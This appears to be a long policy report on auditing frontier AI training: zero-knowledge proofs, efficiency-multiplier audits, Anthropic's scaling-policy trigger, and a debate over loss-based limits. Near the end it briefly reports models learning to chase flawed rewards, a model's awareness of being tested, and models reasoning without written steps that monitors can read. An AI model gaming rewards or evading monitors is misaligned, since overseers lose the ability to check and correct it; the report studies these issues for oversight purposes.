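A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The lab first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of its secret data that keeps it from changing the data later. It then expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations. The verifier issues random challenges that combine the equations, and if even one equation is false, the lab's answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. The lab masks its answers with random values so that they don't reveal the data. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but not the lab or a chip maker.

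Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes far longer than the computation it proves. In their survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes up to 15 minutes on an A100. The pass itself needs about 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP, which the same chip could perform in under half a second. For fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

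Proofs are slow to produce partly because AI chips work fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use exact whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The lab also has to account for every intermediate value. For a single fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory.

About 100,000 H100s can perform a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. If proving the run takes a thousand times as much chip time, the same chips would need 1,000 months, or 83 years. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million and the proof about $140 billion. These figures are optimistic because the factor of a thousand comes from training a small add-on, not a whole model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 times for full training, and at that rate the proof would take the same chips more than 40,000 years.

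Ordinary proofs of training conceal the data and the parameters, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure remains visible in the program that checks the proof. That procedure may be a frontier lab's most valuable secret.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed combining proofs with sampling to solve both problems. The lab would commit in advance to its starting parameters, its data and a private description of the model. During training it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while a monitor hashed the traffic between machines. The auditor would then challenge randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, and the lab would prove only those. Each proof would also update a running count of FLOP and fail if the count passed a declared maximum.

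The monitor would help catch a single false segment that random re-runs miss. A lab that secretly trained for twice as many steps would send updates across the network twice as often, so the auditor could find the extra steps by comparing the number of updates the monitor recorded with the number of steps the lab reported.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training would cost 2–10% more, mostly because the lab would have to make it exactly repeatable. A broad set of challenges for a $100 million run would add about $326,000, and checking only a compute limit might cost $15,000 to $25,000. These are projections for a system that doesn't exist. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, and the researchers say they would have to redesign the method if they met a fundamental obstacle there.

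They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. The first version would cover only single-site pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, so it couldn't certify a model like Beam.

### What a certifier could use now

A certifier could start by inspecting and re-executing training at the lab. Before training, the lab would give the auditor hashes of its code, data and settings, and the auditor would supply the random seed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes how existing tools for signing software could bind such records to the finished model. A signature wouldn't make the records true, but it would reveal whether the lab changed them later.

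During the run, the auditor would choose segments at random, add those where the model changed most, and watch the lab repeat them on its own machines. Small numerical differences would be acceptable because the auditor is looking for months of hidden training. The auditor would leave with one sentence giving an upper limit. Nobody appears to have tried this on a frontier run, and storing the checkpoints would be expensive, but every part of the procedure already exists.

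Enclaves could already do the final arithmetic for a regulator that trusts the chip maker. Training Witnesses would first need signing software that the lab can't attack and tests on models at least a hundred times larger. Zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs are still at the research stage.

All of these methods check a run that the lab has declared. Detecting undeclared runs without exposing a site's other work is a separate problem. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* suggests testing whether a data centre's work is "compartmentalized", which is naturally true of answering users' queries but not of frontier training. A site that passed could keep the details of its work private.

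## Can a claimed efficiency gain be audited at all?

A verified compute total wouldn't show which of two labs is ahead, because one of them may train more efficiently. Suppose lab A trains its best model with 10^26 FLOP and claims an efficiency multiplier of 3. Lab B uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP and claims a multiplier of 8. Their effective compute would be:

lab A: 10^26 × 3 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

lab B: 5 × 10^25 × 8 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

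B's apparent lead may not be real, because each lab measured its multiplier against its own old recipe, and B's may have been worse. If B's baseline was half as efficient as A's, B's multiplier would be only 4 against A's baseline, its effective compute would fall to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and A would be ahead. Neither lab has misreported anything, so an auditor could confirm both compute totals and both multipliers and still publish the wrong ranking.

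### Why one recipe has many multipliers

Even with a single baseline, the multiplier can change with the size of the training run. Suppose the pretraining loss under the old recipe follows the curve that Reflection fitted, and the new recipe has the same floor but an exponent 10% steeper:

old recipe: L = aC^b + c

new recipe: L = a′C^(1.1b) + c

To find the multiplier for a run of C FLOP, set the two losses equal and solve for D, the compute that the old recipe would need:

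aD^b = a′C^(1.1b)

D = hC^1.1, where h = (a′/a)^(1/b)

multiplier = D/C = hC^0.1

If the multiplier is 2 at 10^22 FLOP and grows with compute to the power 0.1, then at 10^26 FLOP, with 10,000 times as much compute, it is 2 × 10,000^0.1, or about 5. The lab could truthfully report either number. Davidson's hypothetical example of mixture-of-experts designs corresponds to an exponent about 11% steeper.

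Small errors in the exponent matter a lot when extrapolating this far. If the new exponent were 5% steeper, the multiplier at 10^26 FLOP would be 3.2, and if it were 15% steeper, the multiplier would be 8. Researchers don't know these exponents very precisely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and cites another team's estimates, which ranged from 0.092 to 0.106, a spread of 15%.

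The multiplier also depends on what counts as the same result. A change that helps a model write code may do nothing for its knowledge of history, so a coding test and a history test would give different multipliers. Some improvements save time and energy without reducing the number of operations (FLOP). Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Flash Attention, a faster way of running the attention layers. A lab would count this gain if it measured efficiency in dollars but not if it used FLOP.

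### A sixfold gain every year, or somewhere between none and fiftyfold

Researchers who estimate how quickly the whole field improves run into the same difficulties. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, contains one of the most widely used estimates. They assumed that a model's capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

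capability = k × ln(training compute) + q

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and q is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models in each family with the same recipe at different sizes. The average was 0.168. They then found that q had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

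e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9

The estimate of about sixfold a year comes from three model families with only four models each, and the families disagree. Llama 2 alone implies a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 alone implies 20. Across all three, the plausible range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. If a lab's baseline is two years old, the central estimate implies a multiplier of about 36, but the range is 1 to 2,500.

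The answer also depends on which models count as the frontier. When the researchers tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to a factor of 9 per year. They assumed gains are the same at every scale because they didn't have enough data to test this. Any errors in outside estimates of training compute would carry over into the result.

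### The same improvements at two scales

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out where the gains came from. They cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) for an estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. For most of the improvements, the compute needed rose by less than a factor of two.

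The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains over an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, predicted a total gain of 21.7x, but the actual combination achieved 7.9x. Labs often test changes one at a time, as Reflection did for Beam, so a lab that multiplied its results could overstate its total gain nearly threefold without being dishonest.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. When the researchers extended the curves to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, all the improvements together gave a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the same improvements might give only a 20-fold gain.

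The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated a very long way from tiny models, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that it could be sensitive to the exponent they measured for LSTMs. Estimates of the transformer's contribution also vary widely. The 2024 study put it at about 7 in one version, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to the same study, and their own estimate is about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

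They found that a measured efficiency gain depends on the baseline, which is their most awkward finding for an auditor. In a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built to the same design, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. But the same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero. A lab that used the LSTM baseline could therefore report rapid progress for years without improving its design.

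### Speed-ups that shrank under fair tuning

Optimisers are a simpler case. An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of data, and researchers can replace one with another while keeping the rest of the training recipe the same. Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW against ten alternatives on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with one to eight times the standard amount of training data. For six combinations of model size and data, they tuned every optimiser separately, adjusting one setting at a time until no further change helped. They then used the trends in those settings to choose settings for the largest models.

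Much of the problem was a poorly tuned baseline. Several earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate, AdamW became twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A researcher who compared a well-tuned new optimiser with the untuned AdamW could therefore have reported a twofold gain even if the new optimiser was no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

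No alternative optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW. The speedup from the best ones fell from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 on the largest. Even 1.1 may be too high, because Wen and colleagues mainly counted training tokens, and the best optimisers can use up to 10% more compute per step, so there might be almost no saving in FLOP.

These gains shrank with scale, whereas the transformer's advantage grew. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to results from small models, or even know in advance whether they overstate or understate the gain at larger scale.

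Wen and colleagues also found that two optimisers can switch rank late in training, so comparing them before training ends may identify the wrong one as better. The ranking also changed with the amount of training data. Muon, a popular new optimiser, performed best with the standard amount, but two others did better with eight times as much.

Another careful team, Semenov and colleagues, ran a similar comparison at about the same time. They ranked Muon below two optimisers that Wen and colleagues either didn't cover or would place behind it, based on their results. Wen and colleagues think the rankings differ mainly because Semenov's team used much smaller batches. Wen's team also tuned some settings more thoroughly. Neither team had a lab's commercial reasons to want a particular result.

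### Reinforcement learning, data and distillation

Efficiency gains from changes to a model's design or optimiser are easy to audit, because researchers can compare losses. Pretraining loss can't measure gains from reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on that stage. An auditor would have to use test scores and estimate how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement.

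Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. These models also cost much more to run because they generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. The auditor would have to decide how much reasoning to allow each model, and a higher limit would probably give a higher multiplier. For some tasks, pretraining alone might not reach the reasoning model's score at any scale, in which case the multiplier would have no finite value.

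Claimed gains from better data have a different problem, which is that a model's loss depends on how closely the test text resembles its training text. A new dataset can look efficient simply because it is similar to the test. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues report that the creators of one dataset, DCLM, claim a tenfold improvement, while most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another. A filter that keeps only the best text may also work well for a small training run but leave too little for a large one, which would have to use worse text as well.

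A distilled model's measured efficiency gain depends almost entirely on whether the auditor counts the teacher model's compute. Suppose the teacher took 100 units of compute to train and the student took 3. If the old recipe would have needed 60 units to train an equally good model without a teacher, the student's efficiency multiplier is 20. Including the teacher raises the total to 103 units and lowers the multiplier to about 0.6, which makes distillation look wasteful. Neither figure is right for every purpose, because a lab can use one teacher for many students. The data behind the sixfold estimate exclude distilled models.

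### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic tried for more than two years to base a safety rule on effective compute. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning the tests would give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A fourfold increase between tests then couldn't carry the model past that level.

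Anthropic's policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model without any improvements in technique. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as loss on a test set, but didn't publish the test set, the baseline or the curve.

The missing method matters because there are two reasonable ways to calculate effective compute. Suppose one model has 100 billion active parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, for 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Another has a third as many parameters and 18 trillion tokens, for 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Labs often train small models for a long time because they are cheaper to run. If the two models perform equally well and use the same methods, multiplying FLOP by an efficiency multiplier gives the second model three times the effective compute of the first, while working backwards from performance gives both the same amount. Anthropic's definition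 suggests the second approach, but outsiders couldn't check how the company applied it.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reported that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, up from 38% for Claude 3 Opus. It also reported that effective compute had increased less than fourfold, which kept the model below the threshold for required safety tests. The large coding gain gave readers reason to question the compute claim. Both statements can be true, because a coding score can jump without a similar change in loss, especially if the improvement comes from later stages of training. But readers had no way to tell how far below the threshold the model was. Anthropic ran safety tests anyway, and the UK AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version.

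In October 2024, Anthropic conceded that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions for the sixfold buffer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but restricted it to improvements in the pretrained model. The company planned to measure these on a weighted mix of relevant datasets, such as coding and science, and described the method as an open research question. It had no metric for improvements from fine-tuning and better prompting, so it required a new assessment after six months' worth of them had accumulated.

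The trigger was still in use in 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* applied it to Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Instead of relying on a numerical trigger, it adds a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

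An efficiency figure still appears in the new policy, in a footnote to a threshold that applies if AI doubles the rate of progress. In the footnote's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. With the sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress, the same calculation gives 18-fold and 324-fold. Anyone using this calculation to check whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold would again need to settle the baseline, the measure and the scale.

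### What an audit could look like

An auditor could avoid many of these problems by checking a much narrower claim, one limited to pretraining and measured against a public baseline at sizes that somebody can afford to run. Nobody appears to have audited a frontier lab's multiplier this way, but public competitions already use most of the necessary rules.

The best-known benchmark of training speed is MLPerf, which chip makers have used since 2018 to compare their hardware. In its main division, everyone trains the same model on the same data until it reaches a fixed level of quality, and the fastest time wins. Competitors review one another's entries. Because MLPerf is designed to compare hardware, it holds the training method constant. An efficiency audit would have to vary the method and hold the hardware constant.

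AlgoPerf, from the same organisation, does roughly that. Entrants submit training algorithms, and the organisers run them on identical hardware. Entrants who want to tune their algorithm must state in advance which settings may vary and by how much, and each gets the same number of attempts. The organisers also test the algorithms on unseen variations of the tasks. In the first results, published in 2024, the best entry trained about 28% faster than the baseline. Wen and colleagues note that AlgoPerf and their own study reached similar conclusions about which kinds of optimiser help, which is encouraging because the two used very different methods.

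The NanoGPT speedrun is much less formal. Volunteers compete to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100s. They publish their code and logs, and must repeat a run enough times to show that the result wasn't luck. Between 2024 and 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. That is a fifteenfold gain, but only for one small model, one dataset and one type of chip, and it includes faster software as well as better algorithms. The Muon optimizer first became known through this contest, but Wen and colleagues found that its advantage shrank to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters.

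For an audit, the parties would first choose a complete baseline recipe with public code and data, and freeze it. Labs A and B would then both measure their multipliers against that baseline. The baseline would gradually become obsolete, so the auditor would occasionally need to introduce a new one and measure it against the old, as statisticians do when they change the base year of a price index. Each change would add some error.

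The auditor would then run the baseline and the lab's recipe at several sizes, with equal tuning budgets agreed beforehand. The lab's recipe is secret, so these runs would have to take place on the lab's machines, under the sort of inspection already described. The auditor should tune the baseline, because a lab that wants to look efficient has no reason to tune it well.

A lab might also want to look inefficient, for example if a law limited effective compute, and could give the auditor a worse recipe than the one it uses. To catch this, the auditor could measure the loss of the lab's largest model before reinforcement learning. If the loss was much lower than predicted from the small runs, either the recipe was not the real one or the curve fitted to those runs was wrong, and the auditor would have to find out which.

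The auditor would test both recipes on text that the lab had never seen. With an exponent of 0.093, the value that Gundlach and colleagues measured, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If the gap between a model's loss and the floor is 1% smaller, the model appears to have used 11% more compute. If some of the test text leaked into the lab's training data and shrank that gap by 5%, the recipe would seem 1.7 times as efficient as it was. The auditor would also need to measure loss per byte of text, because labs divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't comparable.

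### What it would cost, and how much error would remain

An H100 at 40% utilisation needs about 69,000 hours to perform 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A reasonable audit might include many runs at the small sizes, where tuning is cheap, and only a few at the large ones:

| FLOP per run | Runs of each recipe | FLOP for both recipes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 20 | 4 × 10^21 | $6,000 |
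| 10^21 | 20 | 4 × 10^22 | $56,000 |
| 10^22 | 20 | 4 × 10^23 | $560,000 |
| 10^23 | 3 | 6 × 10^23 | $830,000 |
| 10^24 | 1 | 2 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| Total | 64 | 3.0 × 10^24 | $4.2 million |

The total is about 3% of the compute in a run of 10^26 FLOP. A thousand H100s could finish it in three months. A leading lab could easily afford this, even with the added cost of staff. A direct test at full scale would cost far more. To confirm lab B's multiplier of 8, somebody would have to train a model with B's old recipe, using 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That would cost about $560 million and produce a model equivalent to one B already has.

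The auditor therefore has to extrapolate. The recipe from the earlier derivation has a true multiplier of 1.26 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.2 at 10^24 and 5 at 10^26. Suppose an auditor draws the trend through the smallest and largest runs, at 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP, and each measurement could be wrong by 10%. In the worst case, the two errors point in opposite directions and tilt the trend, so the estimate for 10^26 FLOP could be anywhere from 4.1 to 6.1.

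An audit that stopped at 10^22 FLOP would cost only about $620,000, but its estimate for 10^26 FLOP would range from 3.0 to 8.2. Most of the spending in the full audit goes toward bringing the largest test run closer in scale to the real training run.

With B's multiplier corrected to 4, the full audit would put A's effective compute at 2.4 to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP and B's at 1.6 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The ranges just touch, so the auditor could say that A is very probably ahead. The ranges from the cheaper audit would overlap widely.

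These ranges cover only measurement error. They assume that the trend continues beyond the largest test run, and experienced researchers have been wrong about that. In 2020, a team that included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei published rules for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. Later work found that they had misjudged the exponents, partly because their models were small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the corrected rules, known as Chinchilla scaling, improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. The two sets of rules gave similar results at the sizes the first team tested and diverged only at larger ones, so an audit at the smaller sizes would have missed most of the gain.

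The auditor should therefore publish the measured range at 10^24 FLOP (2.9 to 3.5 in this example) separately from the projection to 10^26.

### Is a narrow answer worth having?

The case against certifying multipliers is that a narrow audit wouldn't tell people what they want to know, which is whether a lab is ahead or whether its next model will be dangerous. Much of the relevant progress now comes from reinforcement learning and data, which the audit would leave out or measure badly. Gundlach and colleagues don't discuss certification, but they conclude that a single efficiency number captures algorithmic progress only partially. Anthropic had complete access to its own models and good reasons to make the measure work, and it still ended up counting some improvements in months. A certificate might also lead people to trust a fragile number more than they should. A regulator that mainly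 wants to track capability could measure the finished model's loss or test scores instead of certifying a multiplier.

Supporters of narrow audits can point to Wen and colleagues, who showed that many claims of twofold gains came from badly tuned baselines, though they didn't settle how good optimisers are at frontier scale. An auditor with similar rules could expose a lab whose claimed multiplier of 8 was really 4. Gundlach and colleagues also say that efficiency trends can be meaningful when measured against a fixed reference, which a shared baseline would provide. If two labs' models get the same capability scores, only an efficiency measurement can show which lab could do much better with more chips. That would matter to a government that wants to limit covert projects.

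The critics are right that an auditor can't certify a claim like "our methods are eight times as efficient", because it doesn't specify the baseline, test set or size of run. If a claim does specify these, another team could repeat the experiment and get roughly the same answer. How useful that answer is depends on the decision it informs. If a rule limited effective compute to 10^27 FLOP relative to the shared baseline, a lab with a run of 10^26 FLOP and a projected multiplier of 4.1 to 6.1 would be under the limit even if the projection were off by half. If the limit were 5 × 10^26, an auditor couldn't tell from the same result whether the lab had exceeded it.

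## Could a shared loss or capability score replace the compute figure?

An efficiency multiplier is useful mainly because it helps predict a model's capability from its compute figure. A verifier could instead measure the model directly. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated how to do this, and each published figures that labs rarely share.

### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist began the exchange on 22 November with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that labs should compare their models by pretraining loss. He published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood.

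Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0 for certainty. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in the text.

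OpenAI tested its models on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.732. Pachocki wrote that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. He expected further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but didn't know what they would be.

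He proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Labs would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He favoured loss because it sums up many abilities in one number and keeps falling after scores on ordinary tests can rise no further. It might also signal abilities nobody has tested for, and labs can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

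Loss has a clear advantage over compute because a better training method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same, so nobody has to agree on a baseline or calculate a multiplier. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made a similar point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Kaplan opposes relying on loss alone but thinks it reflects capability much better than total training compute does.

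### When loss and capability moved apart

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

The choice of trend matters to anyone setting a limit. From 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's window of 0.68–0.70 in two and a half to four months at the recent rate, but in about one and a half to two and a half years at the older rate.

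People disagree about why the curve bent. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test text is small. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for that change.

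If lower loss meant proportionally higher capability, test scores should also have started rising faster in 2026. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's index shows such a change. The rise in OpenAI's ECI scores had already sped up in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun that year, says the rate of increase roughly doubled when reasoning models appeared. Yet the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

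Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, which they called a hypothesis. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The indices let models write at length before answering, so scores can rise even when the pretrained base model has barely improved.

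### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He also gave scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, known as AECI. 机器之心 reproduces both sets of figures, including these:

| Lab | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
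| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or 0.043 a year. The decline accelerated less than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026.

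Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He modelled the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their release dates and their base models' loss. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of progress might therefore continue under such a limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know whether this applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit made labs put more effort into everything except pretraining.

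Kaplan also thinks labs could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a lab has little reason to keep it low. It could change the last phase of pretraining, when the size of each update normally shrinks, or train the model partly on a different objective. Neither would necessarily weaken the finished product.

A lab could easily raise its model's loss without making the model less capable. Suppose it changed the model to reserve 10% of its probability for meaningless tokens, which the product then ignored. Every real token would get 0.9 times its former probability, adding −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the loss. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model would rise from 0.732 to 0.837, making it appear weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. A verifier could adjust for this trick, but the effects of changes made during training would be harder to correct.

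Loss can be misleading even if nobody cheats, because confident mistakes raise it sharply. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower loss. Suppose one model ranks the right token first 80% of the time, giving it a probability of 90% in those cases and 1% in the rest. Its loss is 1.01. Another model ranks the right token first only 60% of the time, giving it 70% in those cases and 20% in the rest. Its loss is lower, at 0.86, although it is right less often.

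Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards riskier training. They could apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one can teach a model to chase scores in ways nobody intended. Kaplan links flawed environments to some recent incidents.

He supports this with misalignment scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. The scores fell as the base models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But four models from one lab are limited evidence, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its low score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

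Stronger pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither lab's evidence shows which kind of training is riskier.

### Designing a common loss test

The table can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better base model, because the labs tested their models on different texts and their loss figures aren't in a common unit. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal.

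An auditor of efficiency claims would adjust for differences in tokenization by measuring loss per byte of text. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes and each has a total loss of 200. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5, but both have a loss of 0.2 per byte. Software for this already exists. Marin's *Perplexity gap analysis* describes one open-source tool.

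A shared text is harder to arrange. A third party would have to keep it secret so that no lab could train on it. It should also be newer than the models' training data and written by people, since a model may predict text in its own style unusually well. Critics of OpenAI's curve worried that a test made only of code would favor recent models, which train on more code. Ivanov tested code, web pages and a miscellaneous mix, and the choice hardly changed his result.

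The tester would also have to fix how much earlier text a model sees before each prediction, because more context usually lowers the loss. Running the test on a lab's machines could expose the text, so each round would need new text. The tester could run the same open models in every round to link the results across rounds.

Computing a shared loss would cost far less than auditing an efficiency multiplier. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 2 × 10^19 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, or about 14 hours of H100 time at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that would cost less than $30, compared with about $4.2 million for the audit.

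Access is the main obstacle. This test needs the base model, but labs usually sell models that have been through reinforcement learning, and the strongest base model may be unreleased. The test could run inside the lab, under the same kind of inspection as a compute audit, and the lab would have to share only the final score. Embedded evaluators, which OpenAI has now also promised to accept, would be well placed to run it.

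The tester must also know that the lab has supplied the right model. A lab that wanted to stay under a limit could submit an earlier checkpoint and use the finished one in its product. To rule this out, the tester could record a hash of the base model, then use the training logs to check that reinforcement learning started from it. A loss certificate would still depend on some of the same records as a compute certificate.

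### What a capability score depends on

The ECI measures the finished model, so it includes the gains that loss misses. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online reference page, explains that it uses item response theory, a method for placing test-takers and questions on one scale. In the version from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

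Here, s is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once gives each model a single score, even if it hasn't been tested on every benchmark.

Two indices built this way can still give different results. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and *Epoch AI*, from the same reference site, warns that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. The comparison with OpenAI isn't quite equal either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

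Test scores also depend on how much computation a model may use when answering. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts raise its chance to 65%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on a fourth, which came from a coding test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools. A certificate would have to state the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the limit on output tokens.

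Kaplan argues that labs can't easily make a capability score look worse, because they would have to weaken their product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This argument is less convincing for an unreleased model, because no customers would be affected if the lab weakened it. Unless outsiders ran the tests themselves, a lab could understate the model's abilities by limiting its reasoning time.

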